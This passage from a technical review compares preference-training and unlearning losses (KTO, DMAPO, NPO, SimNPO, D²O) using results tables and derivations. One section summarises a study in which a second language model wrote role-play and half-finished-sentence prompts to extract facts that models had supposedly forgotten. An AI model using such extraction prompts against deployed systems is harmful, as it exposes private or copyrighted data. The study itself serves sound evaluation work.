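Because $Z(x)$ is intractable, Bai and colleagues use one threshold for every prompt, the median of all scores in the dataset. They use it to train image and video generators with BCO's cross-entropy loss, but without the shift. They weight each example by $1 + c\,\lvert s - \tau \rvert$, where $s$ is the example's score, $\tau$ is the threshold and $c$ is a hyperparameter.

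They tested how much the position of the cut matters by training the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of human comparisons between images. Before training, they turned each image's wins into a score. The table shows the average rating from the reward model ImageReward on three sets of test prompts.

| Cut | Pick-a-Pic | PartiPrompts | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
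| 10th percentile | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 30th percentile | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Median | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 70th percentile | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 90th percentile | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Here a cut that was too strict did more harm than one that was too lenient. The differences were smaller on other scorers, and one that measures how well an image matches its text gave the 90th-percentile cut its highest score on two of the three prompt sets. The percentiles may also be inexact, because a median cut should mark at least half of the images good, but Bai and colleagues report 237,530 good images and 690,538 bad ones.

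Weighting by distance seems to help. Five reward models scored images from a run with $c$ at 5 higher than those from a run with $c$ at 1 on 59% to 67% of prompts. Larger values gave mixed results. The weights restore some of the distance information that the labels lose, but an answer with a fixed label still has no finite best log-ratio.

Bai and colleagues also argue that their labels approach the ideal ones as the estimates of the scores and the cut improve, but this argument leaves out the differences between prompts. More data makes the median more precise but does not move it to each prompt's own cut. They do acknowledge that separate cuts may work better when scores vary strongly between prompts.

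### Discarding the middle

A developer can also keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring samples. The online version of KTO in *Humanline* (2025) does this separately for each prompt. In every round, the current model writes eight answers to each of 1,024 prompts, and a reward model scores them. The method labels the best answer good and the worst bad, and discards the other six. If the gap between the best and worst scores is below a threshold, it discards the whole prompt, which happens about 18% of the time. However, the best of eight bad answers can still be labeled good. *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* (2024) describes an alternative that keeps every pair and weights both of its answers by the gap between their scores.

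*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed score cutoffs and discards the answers in the wide band between them. Its method, DMAPO, starts with 13,559 prompts and four answers to each, written by Mistral-7B-Instruct. Three copies of Qwen3-8B then rated all 54,236 answers from 1 to 10, one copy for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and subtracted up to 0.15 from all three ratings.

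DMAPO labels an answer good if all three adjusted ratings are at least 7, and bad if all three are at most 4. In both cases, the variance of the three ratings must also be below 2.5. It discards all other answers, which leaves 1,871 (3.45%), of which 951 are good and 920 are bad.

The score cutoffs account for most of the selection. Three ratings between 7 and 10 can have a variance of at most 3, so the limit on disagreement excludes little beyond combinations such as 7, 7 and 10. But Yao and colleagues report that removing the limit more than doubled the dataset, to about 4,297 answers, so they may have loosened the cutoffs in that version too.

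Requiring every rating to be low also leaves some harmful answers without a bad label. One answer claimed that fasting cures diabetes and raises IQ by 20 points. It got 6 for helpfulness, 3 for accuracy and 7 for conciseness, so DMAPO discarded it. The fixed cuts also create a problem when a prompt supplies only good or only bad answers, because the labels may partly reflect how easy the prompt was. At least 515 of the 1,871 answers came from such prompts, and only 614 prompts supplied both a good and a bad answer.

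### What DMAPO gained

Yao and colleagues trained Mistral on these answers with KTO. In the table, MT-Bench is the average mark out of 10 that GPT-4o gave the model's answers to 80 multi-turn questions. The win rate is against text-davinci-003, a much older model, and is corrected for answer length. IFEval is the percentage of prompts on which the model followed every instruction that a program can check.

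| Training data for KTO | Examples | MT-Bench | Win rate | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.41 | 93.2 | 52.7 |
| Ordinary preference data | 20,000 | 7.25 | 91.8 | 54.0 |
| Random sample of Mistral's answers | 1,871 | 7.10 | 91.6 | 52.8 |
| Highest helpfulness ratings | 1,871 | 7.18 | 92.0 | 53.2 |
| Random subset without variance limit | 1,871 | 7.20 | 91.8 | 53.3 |
| DMAPO | 1,871 | 7.50 | 95.5 | 57.3 |

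All the trained models share the same starting model, loss and training settings. The comparison with ordinary KTO changes both the examples and their number. The models in the three rows above DMAPO were trained on the same number of examples as DMAPO, drawn from the same pool of Mistral's answers, so a smaller dataset alone cannot explain the gain. These comparisons still don't isolate the effect of the selection rule, because Yao and colleagues do not say how they labelled the random answers, and a set of the most helpful answers presumably contains few or no bad examples.

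The trained model scored 7.50 on MT-Bench, only 0.09 above the untrained model, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between training runs. The gain is also fragile. Removing the flaw-finding step added only 172 answers to the dataset, but the score fell to 7.24. Accepting 5% of the answers gave 7.25, and accepting 1% gave 7.18. Yet replacing the Qwen evaluators with other models changed more than a quarter of the selection and still gave 7.45 or 7.46. It is unclear why 172 extra answers would lower the score more than that larger change. If the researchers chose their settings by MT-Bench score, the 7.50 is somewhat optimistic.

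The MT-Bench score for mathematics fell from 6.45 to 5.70. It fell less with ordinary KTO, to 6.00, and more with DPO, to 4.70. Yao and colleagues suggest that the conciseness rating penalised long derivations and that the data contained few mathematical prompts. The first explanation is another case in which labels from a fixed cutoff depend on the prompt as well as the quality of the answer, since a proof needs more words than a definition.

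On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method kept almost the same share of answers (3.41%), but the trained model scored 7.80 on MT-Bench, slightly below its 7.85 before this training. Llama trained with ordinary KTO scored lower, at 7.68.

Mistral's most impressive figure, a win rate of 90.7% over the untrained model, is weak evidence of the quality of its answers. The win rate is based on the probabilities that the two models assign to stored answers, not on answers they write. Its labels also come from the same Qwen evaluators that selected the training data. Training on the random sample raised the win rate to 78.3% but lowered the MT-Bench score, and Llama reached 89.5% without improving on MT-Bench.

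Yao and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, which were not used in the selection, compare written answers. On 129 held-out prompts, DMAPO's wins exceeded its losses by 23 to 32 percentage points. On 200 prompts from a different source, judged by GPT-4o alone, the lead was 24 to 28 points. This is much better evidence, but DMAPO was compared with Mistral models trained with SimPO and two other methods. The comparisons did not include the untrained model or ordinary KTO, so the results do not show how much DMAPO improved on its starting point.

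Using the small dataset also took more computation overall. Writing and rating the answers took 13.2 GPU-hours and training took 0.6, compared with 3.8 hours for ordinary KTO on existing data.

### KTO and DPO on the same pool

Yao and colleagues could form only 742 pairs from the answers DMAPO selected. The model they trained on those pairs with DPO scored 7.35 on MT-Bench, while the model trained with KTO on all 1,871 answers scored 7.50. Both methods drew on the same pool of answers but used different amounts of data.

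In *Bathys*, KTO improved two search agents and DPO made both worse, but the comparison has a similar limitation. Chen and colleagues used the same pool of search sessions, starting models, beta, learning rate, batch size and test questions for both methods. KTO trained on 10,672 single sessions, half of them good, and DPO on 7,080 pairs. Chen and colleagues say they compared two complete recipes and did not isolate the effect of the loss. Sharing a learning rate also doesn't treat the methods equally, since Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a higher one for KTO than for DPO.

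*Bathys* labels sessions using a list of requirements rather than a threshold on a single score. A session that fails any requirement is labelled bad, whereas DMAPO gives a bad label only when all three ratings are low. KTO's lead is a reason to try it on such data, but it doesn't prove that KTO's loss is better.

### Labels for single steps

A bad label on a whole session or program also applies to the parts that were right. If an agent makes nine correct clicks and one wrong one, the label discourages all ten. *Step-KTO* (2025) addressed this in mathematics by adding good and bad labels for individual steps of a solution, and later work has applied the idea to computer use and programming.

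In *STEVE*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to check each action of an agent that operates Windows. GPT-4o saw the screen before and after the action, along with the agent's reasoning, and judged whether the action helped. Lu and colleagues trained with KTO because two attempts at a task rarely pass through the same state, which would have made pairs hard to collect.

A model with 7 billion parameters completed 14.2% of 154 test tasks after KTO and 7.1% after supervised fine-tuning. The two runs differed in data as well as loss, because supervised fine-tuning can use only the good steps and KTO also had several rounds of new sessions. Lu and colleagues did not test DPO. They found that GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 92.3% of the good steps among the first seven, but less often on later steps, which depend more on what came before.

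Programs allow a stricter check. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, split programs into functions and test each one separately. A language model first rewrites a correct solution as several functions and generates test inputs for each. The model being trained then fills in the empty functions, eight times per problem. To label a function, the procedure inserts it into the correct solution, leaves the other functions unchanged and runs the tests. The dataset's own tests label the whole program. With all class weights at 1, the loss for a program of $n$ functions is

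$$\ell = 1 - v(x,y) + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} (1 - v_i),$$

where $v(x,y)$ is the usual KTO value of the whole program and $v_i$ is the same formula applied to the tokens of function $i$, with its own reference point. The sum covers only functions with valid tests.

A failing program might have three correct functions and one faulty one. At the start of training, with a beta of 0.1, the program's bad label pushes down the probability of every token with a strength of 0.025. The faulty function's own label adds a quarter of that, for a total of 0.031, while each correct function's label subtracts a quarter, leaving 0.019. The correct functions therefore still become less likely, but more slowly than the faulty one.

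Even this modest correction helped on hard problems. Nechnech and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct three times with each method. With function labels, the average pass rate was 12.8% on BigCodeBench Hard and 12.3% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 11.3% and 10.9% for plain KTO. The other five benchmark scores differed by at most 0.2 points. This is the cleanest comparison of the group because plain KTO used the same programs and whole-program labels, and lacked only the function labels.

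The function labels were also good at locating faults. Replacing the functions marked bad with correct versions repaired 74.9% of failing programs, compared with 1.2% for replacing the same number of functions marked good. But tests can miss errors. In one case, every function in a wrong program passed because the only surviving test used an empty input. Training on function labels alone gave 10.0% on BigCodeBench Hard, against 10.1% for the untrained model, so it makes sense to keep the label for the whole program.

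Finally, Nechnech and colleagues replaced the test results with the judgments of a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, which read each function and its tests without running them. The pass rate on BigCodeBench Hard fell to 9.5%, below both plain KTO and the untrained model. The judge had agreed with the tests on 73.2% of a large sample, but it recognised 94.1% of the failing functions and only 52.2% of the working ones. The training data contained about 2.5 working functions for every failing one, so at those error rates more than half of the functions that the judge marked bad would have been correct.

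## NPO: learning only from answers to avoid

An NPO training example consists of a prompt and an answer that the model should stop giving. Zhang and colleagues designed NPO for *unlearning*, an attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen part of its training data. Privacy laws in the European Union and California give people a right to have their data deleted, and a model may have memorised that data.

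### Gradient ascent and collapse

An unlearning task splits the training data into a *forget set* and a *retain set*. The ideal result is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining for every deletion request is usually too expensive, so unlearning methods adjust the existing model to approximate the retrained one. This goal differs from teaching the model to refuse. A model trained without any text about a certain person would probably answer questions about them with a guess, because nothing in its training would mark those questions as ones to refuse.

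The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training. Ordinary training raises the log-probability of each text, and gradient ascent lowers it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{forget set}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

A logarithm has no lower limit, so this loss can keep falling without limit. Making an answer a thousand times less likely lowers the loss by 6.9, even if the answer was already very unlikely. Training therefore keeps changing the model long after it has stopped giving the answer, and this affects its other answers because they depend on the same parameters. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. In their tests, the model's general performance soon dropped to zero and its output turned into gibberish. Forgetting also improved only briefly, because a model that writes gibberish does not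 resemble the retrained one.

### Deleting the chosen answer from DPO

An unlearning task supplies only the rejected answer, so Zhang and colleagues drop the chosen answer's implicit reward from the DPO loss. They also multiply the loss by $2/\beta$. With $\rho$ for the log-ratio of the unwanted answer, this gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(-\beta\rho)\big] = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 + e^{\beta\rho}\big)\big].$$

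Dropping the chosen answer's term is equivalent to assuming that the missing answer is as likely under the trained model as under the reference model. The resulting loss is $2/\beta$ times the loss that BCO applies to bad answers, without BCO's shift.

The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, except that each example has a weight:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[W_\theta(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad W_\theta = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^\beta}.$$

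The weight equals $2\sigma(\beta\rho)$. The table compares it with the weights from gradient ascent and from KTO's term for bad answers, at $\beta = 0.1$. The KTO column assumes a reference point of zero and scales the weight so that it also starts at 1.

| Log-ratio of the unwanted answer | Gradient ascent | NPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1.99 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.76 | 0.42 |
| 0 (start of training) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
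| −20 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| −50 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.027 |

NPO's loss includes a logarithm that KTO's omits, so the two differ mainly when an unwanted answer has become more likely than it was before training. This should rarely matter on a forget set, because every log-ratio starts at zero and training lowers it. It matters more if training on other examples can make an unwanted answer more likely.

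Beta determines how soon the weight fades. At a beta of 0.01, the weight at a log-ratio of −20 is still 0.90. For very small beta, $\log(1+e^{\beta\rho})$ is close to $\log 2 + \beta\rho/2$, so the loss for one example approaches

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + \rho.$$

The first term is a constant, and the log-ratio differs from the log-probability only by another constant, so NPO becomes gradient ascent as beta approaches zero.

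### How fast the model drifts

Zhang and colleagues prove how much the weight slows the drift in the simple case of binary logistic regression. They assume that the forget set has no more examples than each input has dimensions, and that the inputs are nearly orthogonal. Under these assumptions, the distance from the starting parameters grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

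To see why, suppose each step changes a single answer's log-ratio in proportion to the answer's weight. Gradient ascent then needs 2.5 times as many steps to reach a log-ratio of −50 as to reach −20, and five times as many to reach −100. With a beta of 0.1, NPO needs about 18 times as many steps to reach −50 as to reach −20, and about 2,600 times as many to reach −100.

NPO still has no stopping point, as with DPO when every label favours the same side. Its loss cannot go below zero, and it reaches zero only when the answer's probability is zero. In practice, training ends long before that.

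### Forgetting invented authors

Most tests of NPO use TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, a benchmark from 2024. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictional authors, each with 20 questions and answers. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 answers and then try to make it forget some of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else. Retraining on only the remaining authors takes little enough compute that researchers can use the result as the ideal model for comparison.

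*Model utility* combines nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. *Forget quality* measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the retrained one. For each question about a forgotten author, the evaluation computes a truth ratio, which is the average length-adjusted probability of five wrong answers divided by that of a correct paraphrase. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the two models' truth ratios. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

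A high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference; there may still be one. The task of forgetting 1% of the authors has only 40 questions, so a given difference is harder to detect than it would be with several hundred. Scores for forget sets of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and reported each method's results from the epoch with its best forget quality, which favours methods that collapse after their peak. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, some older methods also passed the forget-quality threshold, although gradient ascent peaked after six steps and then got much worse. At 5%, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO combined with a loss on the retain set passed while keeping most of the model's utility. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also reports statistically significant forgetting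 with NPO at all three sizes.

The same combination was the only method to pass at 20% and 30%. At 50%, its forget quality was about 0.001, but giving the retain loss five times the weight of the NPO loss raised it above 0.05. With a retain weight of 12, it also passed at 90%. Utility was above 0.55 in both the 50% and 90% tasks with these weights. For these larger tasks, the researchers still measured forget quality on the questions from the 10% task, so the measurement left out most of the forgotten authors.

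Some earlier methods push the model as far as possible from its original answers on the forget set. In these experiments, a moderate and stable distance worked better. The retrained model still writes fluent sentences about the forgotten authors, so a model that imitates it well cannot be too different from the original.

### Against DPO and KTO

To use DPO for unlearning, Zhang and colleagues marked the forget-set answer as rejected and "I don't know", or a variant of it, as chosen. The resulting models also said they did not know the answers to common-sense questions. NPO with the retain loss gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors, much as the retrained model would, and correct answers to other questions. DPO was about as stable as NPO in a small simulation, so its weak results on TOFU may come more from the chosen answer than from the loss. A developer who wants the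 model to admit ignorance could reasonably prefer DPO's behaviour, but a model that never saw the data would not behave that way.

The comparison with KTO tests less than its name suggests. Zhang and colleagues used a modified loss,

$$-\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\big(\beta z_0 - \beta\rho\big),$$

where $z_0$ is the reference point. They estimated it from forget-set questions paired with "I don't know". This version also has the logarithm, which makes it NPO with a moving reference point. It failed to reach a forget quality of 0.05 at 5% and 10%, which suggests that the reference point did not help here. It says little about ordinary KTO.

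### What the retain data teaches

Lowering the probability of one answer raises the total probability of all the others, and the NPO loss does not say which of them should gain. In the best TOFU runs, the retain set provides that information. Its loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{retain set}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

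In the 10% task, the model learns to avoid 400 answers while it also trains on 3,600 correct answers to similar questions about other authors. The correct answers never mention the forgotten authors, but they still show the model what an answer about an author looks like.

Zhang and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 5 on this task. Utility rose throughout, as expected. Surprisingly, forget quality also rose until $\lambda$ reached 2, then declined. They suggest that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts, so the model writes the right kind of sentence with the wrong name or date. The retain loss also helped more when the forget set was larger. NPO's best results therefore relied on the retain loss as well as negative examples.

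### SimNPO and the case against the reference model

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the original NPO paper, argues that NPO measures forgetting against the wrong baseline. The weight depends only on how far an answer's probability has fallen, not on how likely the answer still is. An answer that drops from 90% to 9% gets the same weight as one that drops from 0.1% to 0.01%, although the model would still give the first answer fairly often.

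Fan and colleagues found signs of this imbalance on the 5% task. Forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half of the forgotten answers but 0.58 on the shorter half, which they consider harder to forget. It was close to zero on answers the model had memorised strongly. They also note that every weight is near 1 at the start, so NPO begins much like gradient ascent and the model loses utility in the first epochs.

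Their alternative, SimNPO, removes the reference model and divides the log-probability by the answer's length $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

The margin $\gamma$ is normally zero. If $p$ is the typical (geometric mean) probability of a token in the answer, the weight becomes

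$$\frac{1}{|y|} \cdot \frac{2p^\beta}{1+p^\beta}.$$

With a beta of 1, SimNPO gives a ten-token answer a weight of 0.095 if its typical token has a probability of 0.9, and 0.046 if that probability is 0.3. It therefore gives more weight to well-memorised answers from the first step. A 40-token answer gets a quarter of the weight of a ten-token answer with the same typical token probability.

On the 5% task, with both methods using a retain loss, SimNPO scored 0.99 on forget quality and 0.58 on utility, compared with 0.79 and 0.57 for NPO. Utility before unlearning was 0.62. Fan and colleagues also noticed that the NPO model sometimes kept repeating the same text. When they fine-tuned the unlearned models on a fifth of the forget set to see how easily the information came back, SimNPO's forget quality declined more slowly than NPO's.

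The results are less encouraging on MUSE, a benchmark that uses real news articles and the Harry Potter books. The first two rows show the model before unlearning and the model retrained without the forgotten news articles. The scores measure how well each model answers questions about the articles.

| Model | Forgotten news | Retained news |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Retrained | 33.3 | 53.8 |
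| NPO | 56.9 | 37.6 |
| SimNPO | 44.8 | 39.7 |

NPO removed little of the unwanted knowledge and damaged much of the rest. SimNPO removed more and damaged less, but was still far from the retrained model. On the book data, SimNPO removed too much. It scored zero on the forgotten content, while the retrained model, which had never seen that content, scored 28.9.

Without a reference model, SimNPO has less to keep the trained model close to the original. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with SimNPO often stray far from the original and lose much of their utility, even with a retain loss. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, ranked SimNPO first among eight methods on ten measurements, but they warn that their ranking procedure has limits. They also note that earlier studies implemented NPO differently for TOFU and for MUSE, so two results labelled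 NPO may come from different training procedures.

### Forgetting only some of the words

In a forgotten answer such as "She was born in Lisbon", only "Lisbon" is specific to the fact being forgotten, but NPO also lowers the probability of the common words that appear in other answers. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) report in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* that running NPO on the 5% task reduced utility from 0.76 to 0.11. Fan and colleagues measured a much smaller drop on the same task, from 0.62 to 0.57, so the damage depends heavily on the set-up.

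Zhou and colleagues first separate the unwanted words from the general ones. They either hide each word in turn and have DistilBERT, a small language model that fills in blanks, guess it from the context, or they have ChatGPT mark the words. With the first method, a word counts as general if DistilBERT guesses it correctly. Applying NPO only to the unwanted words helped, but utility still fell by 74% because the general words also became less likely, even though the loss no longer included them.

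The full method therefore makes two more changes. It adds supervised fine-tuning on the general words of the forgotten answers, which turns part of the forget set into positive examples. It also replaces NPO's loss on the unwanted words. A token's probability depends on its raw score, or logit, compared with those of all the other tokens, so training can lower the probability by raising the other logits, which disturbs the whole distribution. The new loss acts on the unwanted token's own logit instead:

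$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|\hat y|} \sum_{i} \big(z_i^{\text{ref}} - z_i^{\theta}\big)\right)\right],$$

where $\hat y$ is the set of unwanted tokens and $z_i^{\text{ref}}$ and $z_i^{\theta}$ are a token's logits before and during unlearning. On the 5% task, this kept most of the model's utility and forgot about as well as NPO did.

### Has the model forgotten or gone quiet?

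Standard tests use plainly worded questions. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, instead had a second language model write and refine prompts designed to extract the forgotten facts, for example through role play or half-finished sentences. They tested NPO, SimNPO and two other fine-tuning methods on the 1% task with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Several of these methods had a forget quality above 0.91, but between 72.8% and 84.3% of the attacks still succeeded, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. These percentages are rough, because the judge counted even a small leak as a success and agreed with a manual check in only seven of ten cases, but the two kinds of test still give very different results.

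Measurements of unlearning can also be misleading. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on the TOFU facts and 30 without them, then tested how well common scores distinguished the two groups. A widely used score for word overlap with the correct answer separated them only moderately well (0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They also found that many unlearned models relearned the facts faster than a model never trained on them learned them, which suggests that some trace of the facts remained.

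This is a serious weakness for private or copyrighted text. It matters less when the aim is to make a poor answer less common, because a developer does not usually mind if a determined user can still extract that answer.

### Low-scoring answers as negatives

A scorer can supply any number of answers to avoid. D is the obvious candidate for the prompt about the sky. If training lowers D's probability from 25% to 1% and the other three answers share the difference equally, the average score rises from 0.50 to 1.04. But the vague answer C gains as much probability as the clear answer A.

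Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, tried to train a safer chatbot from harmful answers alone. They argue that people identify harmful answers more reliably than good ones, and that the preferred answers in safety datasets are often harmful too. Their method, distributional dispreference optimisation (D²O), keeps the structure of DPO but puts the model's own samples in the place of the chosen answer. For each harmful answer $y_l$, the loss is

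$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\bar\rho - \alpha\,\rho_l\big),$$

where $\rho_l$ is the log-ratio of the harmful answer and $\bar\rho$ is the average log-ratio of $K$ samples. Averaging means that one bad sample does little damage. In the experiments $K$ was 11, and both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were 0.1.

Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on about 14,000 prompts from a safety dataset with human labels. In one ablation, they removed the samples from the loss, which leaves NPO without the factor $2/\beta$, although they do not use that name. The table shows harmfulness and helpfulness scores from two reward models and the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to Alpaca's.

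| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1 |
| NPO's loss | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3 |
| DPO, human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4 |
| DPO, own samples over harmful answers | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4 |
| D²O without instructions for the samples | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8 |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8 |

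Ties were common, so a win rate below 50% does not mean that a model got worse. In the run without instructions, GPT-4 rated 80% of the answers as better than or equal to Alpaca's.

NPO's loss did about as well as DPO on the human-labelled pairs, so in this dataset the preferred answers added almost nothing. It also did much better than gradient ascent, as it did on TOFU. But it did much worse than D²O and had the lowest helpfulness score in the table.

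The second-to-last row shows that most of D²O's advantage comes from the instructions, including moral ones, that Duan and colleagues added to the prompts when generating the samples. These instructions made the answers safer and more varied, and without them D²O barely changed the harmfulness score. Samples from the unaltered model only hold the policy near its starting point, whereas samples generated with the instructions give it examples of better answers. In effect, the instructions replace good answers supplied by people, and they play the same part as the retain set in unlearning.

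### Penalising only wrong solutions

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) scored solutions to mathematics problems with a program that checks the final answer. The model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,500 problems. One version of the training lowered the probability of the wrong solutions and ignored the right ones, while another raised the probability of the right solutions and ignored the wrong ones. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and Pass@256 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 256 attempts.

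| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO, both | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, right solutions at weight 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong solutions alone came within a point of PPO on MATH and preserved the variety of solutions that raises Pass@256. AIME has only 30 problems, so the differences in the last column amount to a few problems. Training on wrong solutions also worked well on Qwen3-4B, but training on correct ones did not improve the model.

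Every solution is either right or wrong, so lowering the probability of a wrong solution is the same objective as raising the probability of a right one. This helps explain why purely negative training works. The two versions would have identical gradients if they were averaged exactly over everything the model might write, so the differences in the table must come from training on a few samples at a time and from details of the updates.

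Zhu and colleagues describe how training on a single sampled solution changes the model's logits. Suppose the model is about to write a number and gives "6" a probability of 0.5, "7" 0.3 and "2" 0.2. If it writes "6" and the solution is wrong, the update lowers the logit of "6" and raises those of "7" and "2" in the ratio 3 to 2, matching their existing probabilities. Reinforcing a correct solution instead lowers the logits of all the alternatives, including those that lead to the right answer by another route. The logits of tokens the model is almost certain of, such as those required by basic grammar, change little even when the tokens occur in a wrong solution.

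This procedure differs from NPO in several ways:

- It draws new samples from the current model throughout training, so an error produces no more updates once the model has stopped making it. NPO goes back to the same stored answers.
- It has no reference model. Zhu and colleagues left out the KL penalty because the results were better without it. Their brake is clipping, which stops the push on a token once its probability has fallen by 20% since the model wrote the batch. NPO's brake depends on how far the whole answer has fallen since training began.
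- The identity between avoiding wrong solutions and favouring right ones needs samples from the model itself. A stored collection of bad answers does not have this property.

Performance also declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of purely negative training, but not in the version that gave right solutions a weight of 0.1. The main experiments used only Qwen models, which are already strong at mathematics. In a model with few good alternatives, lowering the probability of wrong answers would do less to raise the probability of right ones.

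### Which bad answers to use

A plausible wrong answer can be a more useful negative than the one with the lowest score. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found on multiple-choice questions that plausible wrong answers had more influence than obviously wrong ones. Training on correct answers alone did little to make the plausible wrong ones less likely. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with convincing reasoning, for use as negatives.

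Much of the content of a near miss is right, however. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), supervised fine-tuning only on solutions with wrong final answers greatly improved a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, although solutions with right answers worked better still. A loss that penalises the whole solution therefore discourages its useful steps too. Zhou and colleagues' word-level method addresses the same problem in unlearning.

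*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), a position paper, groups NPO, D²O, KTO and the work of Zhu and colleagues as evidence for learning from negative examples. But KTO ordinarily trains on good answers as well, D²O uses instructed samples, and NPO does best with a retain set.

None of these experiments applies NPO's own loss to answers that a scorer rated low. The closest is the ablation by Duan and colleagues, in which people had labelled the harmful answers and there was no retain loss to protect the model's helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues left uses beyond unlearning to future work. A developer who wants to try this should pick answers that are bad by a fixed standard, since the worst of four good answers is still good, and add a retain loss on acceptable ones. The scorer could find both kinds among the same samples, but KTO or BCO could then use that mix of good and bad answers directly.

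## Using a whole ranked group instead of one pair

Pairing the best of four scored answers with the worst leaves the middle two unused. Ranking losses extend DPO to the whole ranked group. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the scores themselves.

### The likelihood of a ranking

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which a judge picks the best answer, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage, an answer's chance is its share of the remaining strengths. For the order A, B, C, D,

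$$P = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}} \cdot \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}} \cdot \frac{e^{r_C}}{e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}}.$$

For the sky scores, the probability of this ranking is 0.635 × 0.641 × 0.802, or about 0.33, so even if the scores are right, a judge would produce exactly this order only about a third of the time.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that implicit rewards can replace the scores here too. The unknown factor $Z(x)$ appears above and below the line at every stage, so it cancels. With $y_1$ as the best of $K$ answers and $y_K$ as the worst, the loss is

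$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)}}\right].$$

For two answers, this is the DPO loss.

The alternative is to add up the DPO losses of all six pairs. *LiPO* (2024), which frames preference training as a learning-to-rank problem, covers both options. Adding up the pairs treats the six comparisons as independent, although A over B and B over C already imply A over C. *Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* (2021) notes that pairwise losses ignore the ranking as a whole, so minimising them often fails to produce the best ranking.

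The table shows how strongly each loss pushes an answer's log-probability up or down at the start of training, leaving out the common factor beta. Only the proportions within a row matter.

| Loss | A | B | C | D |
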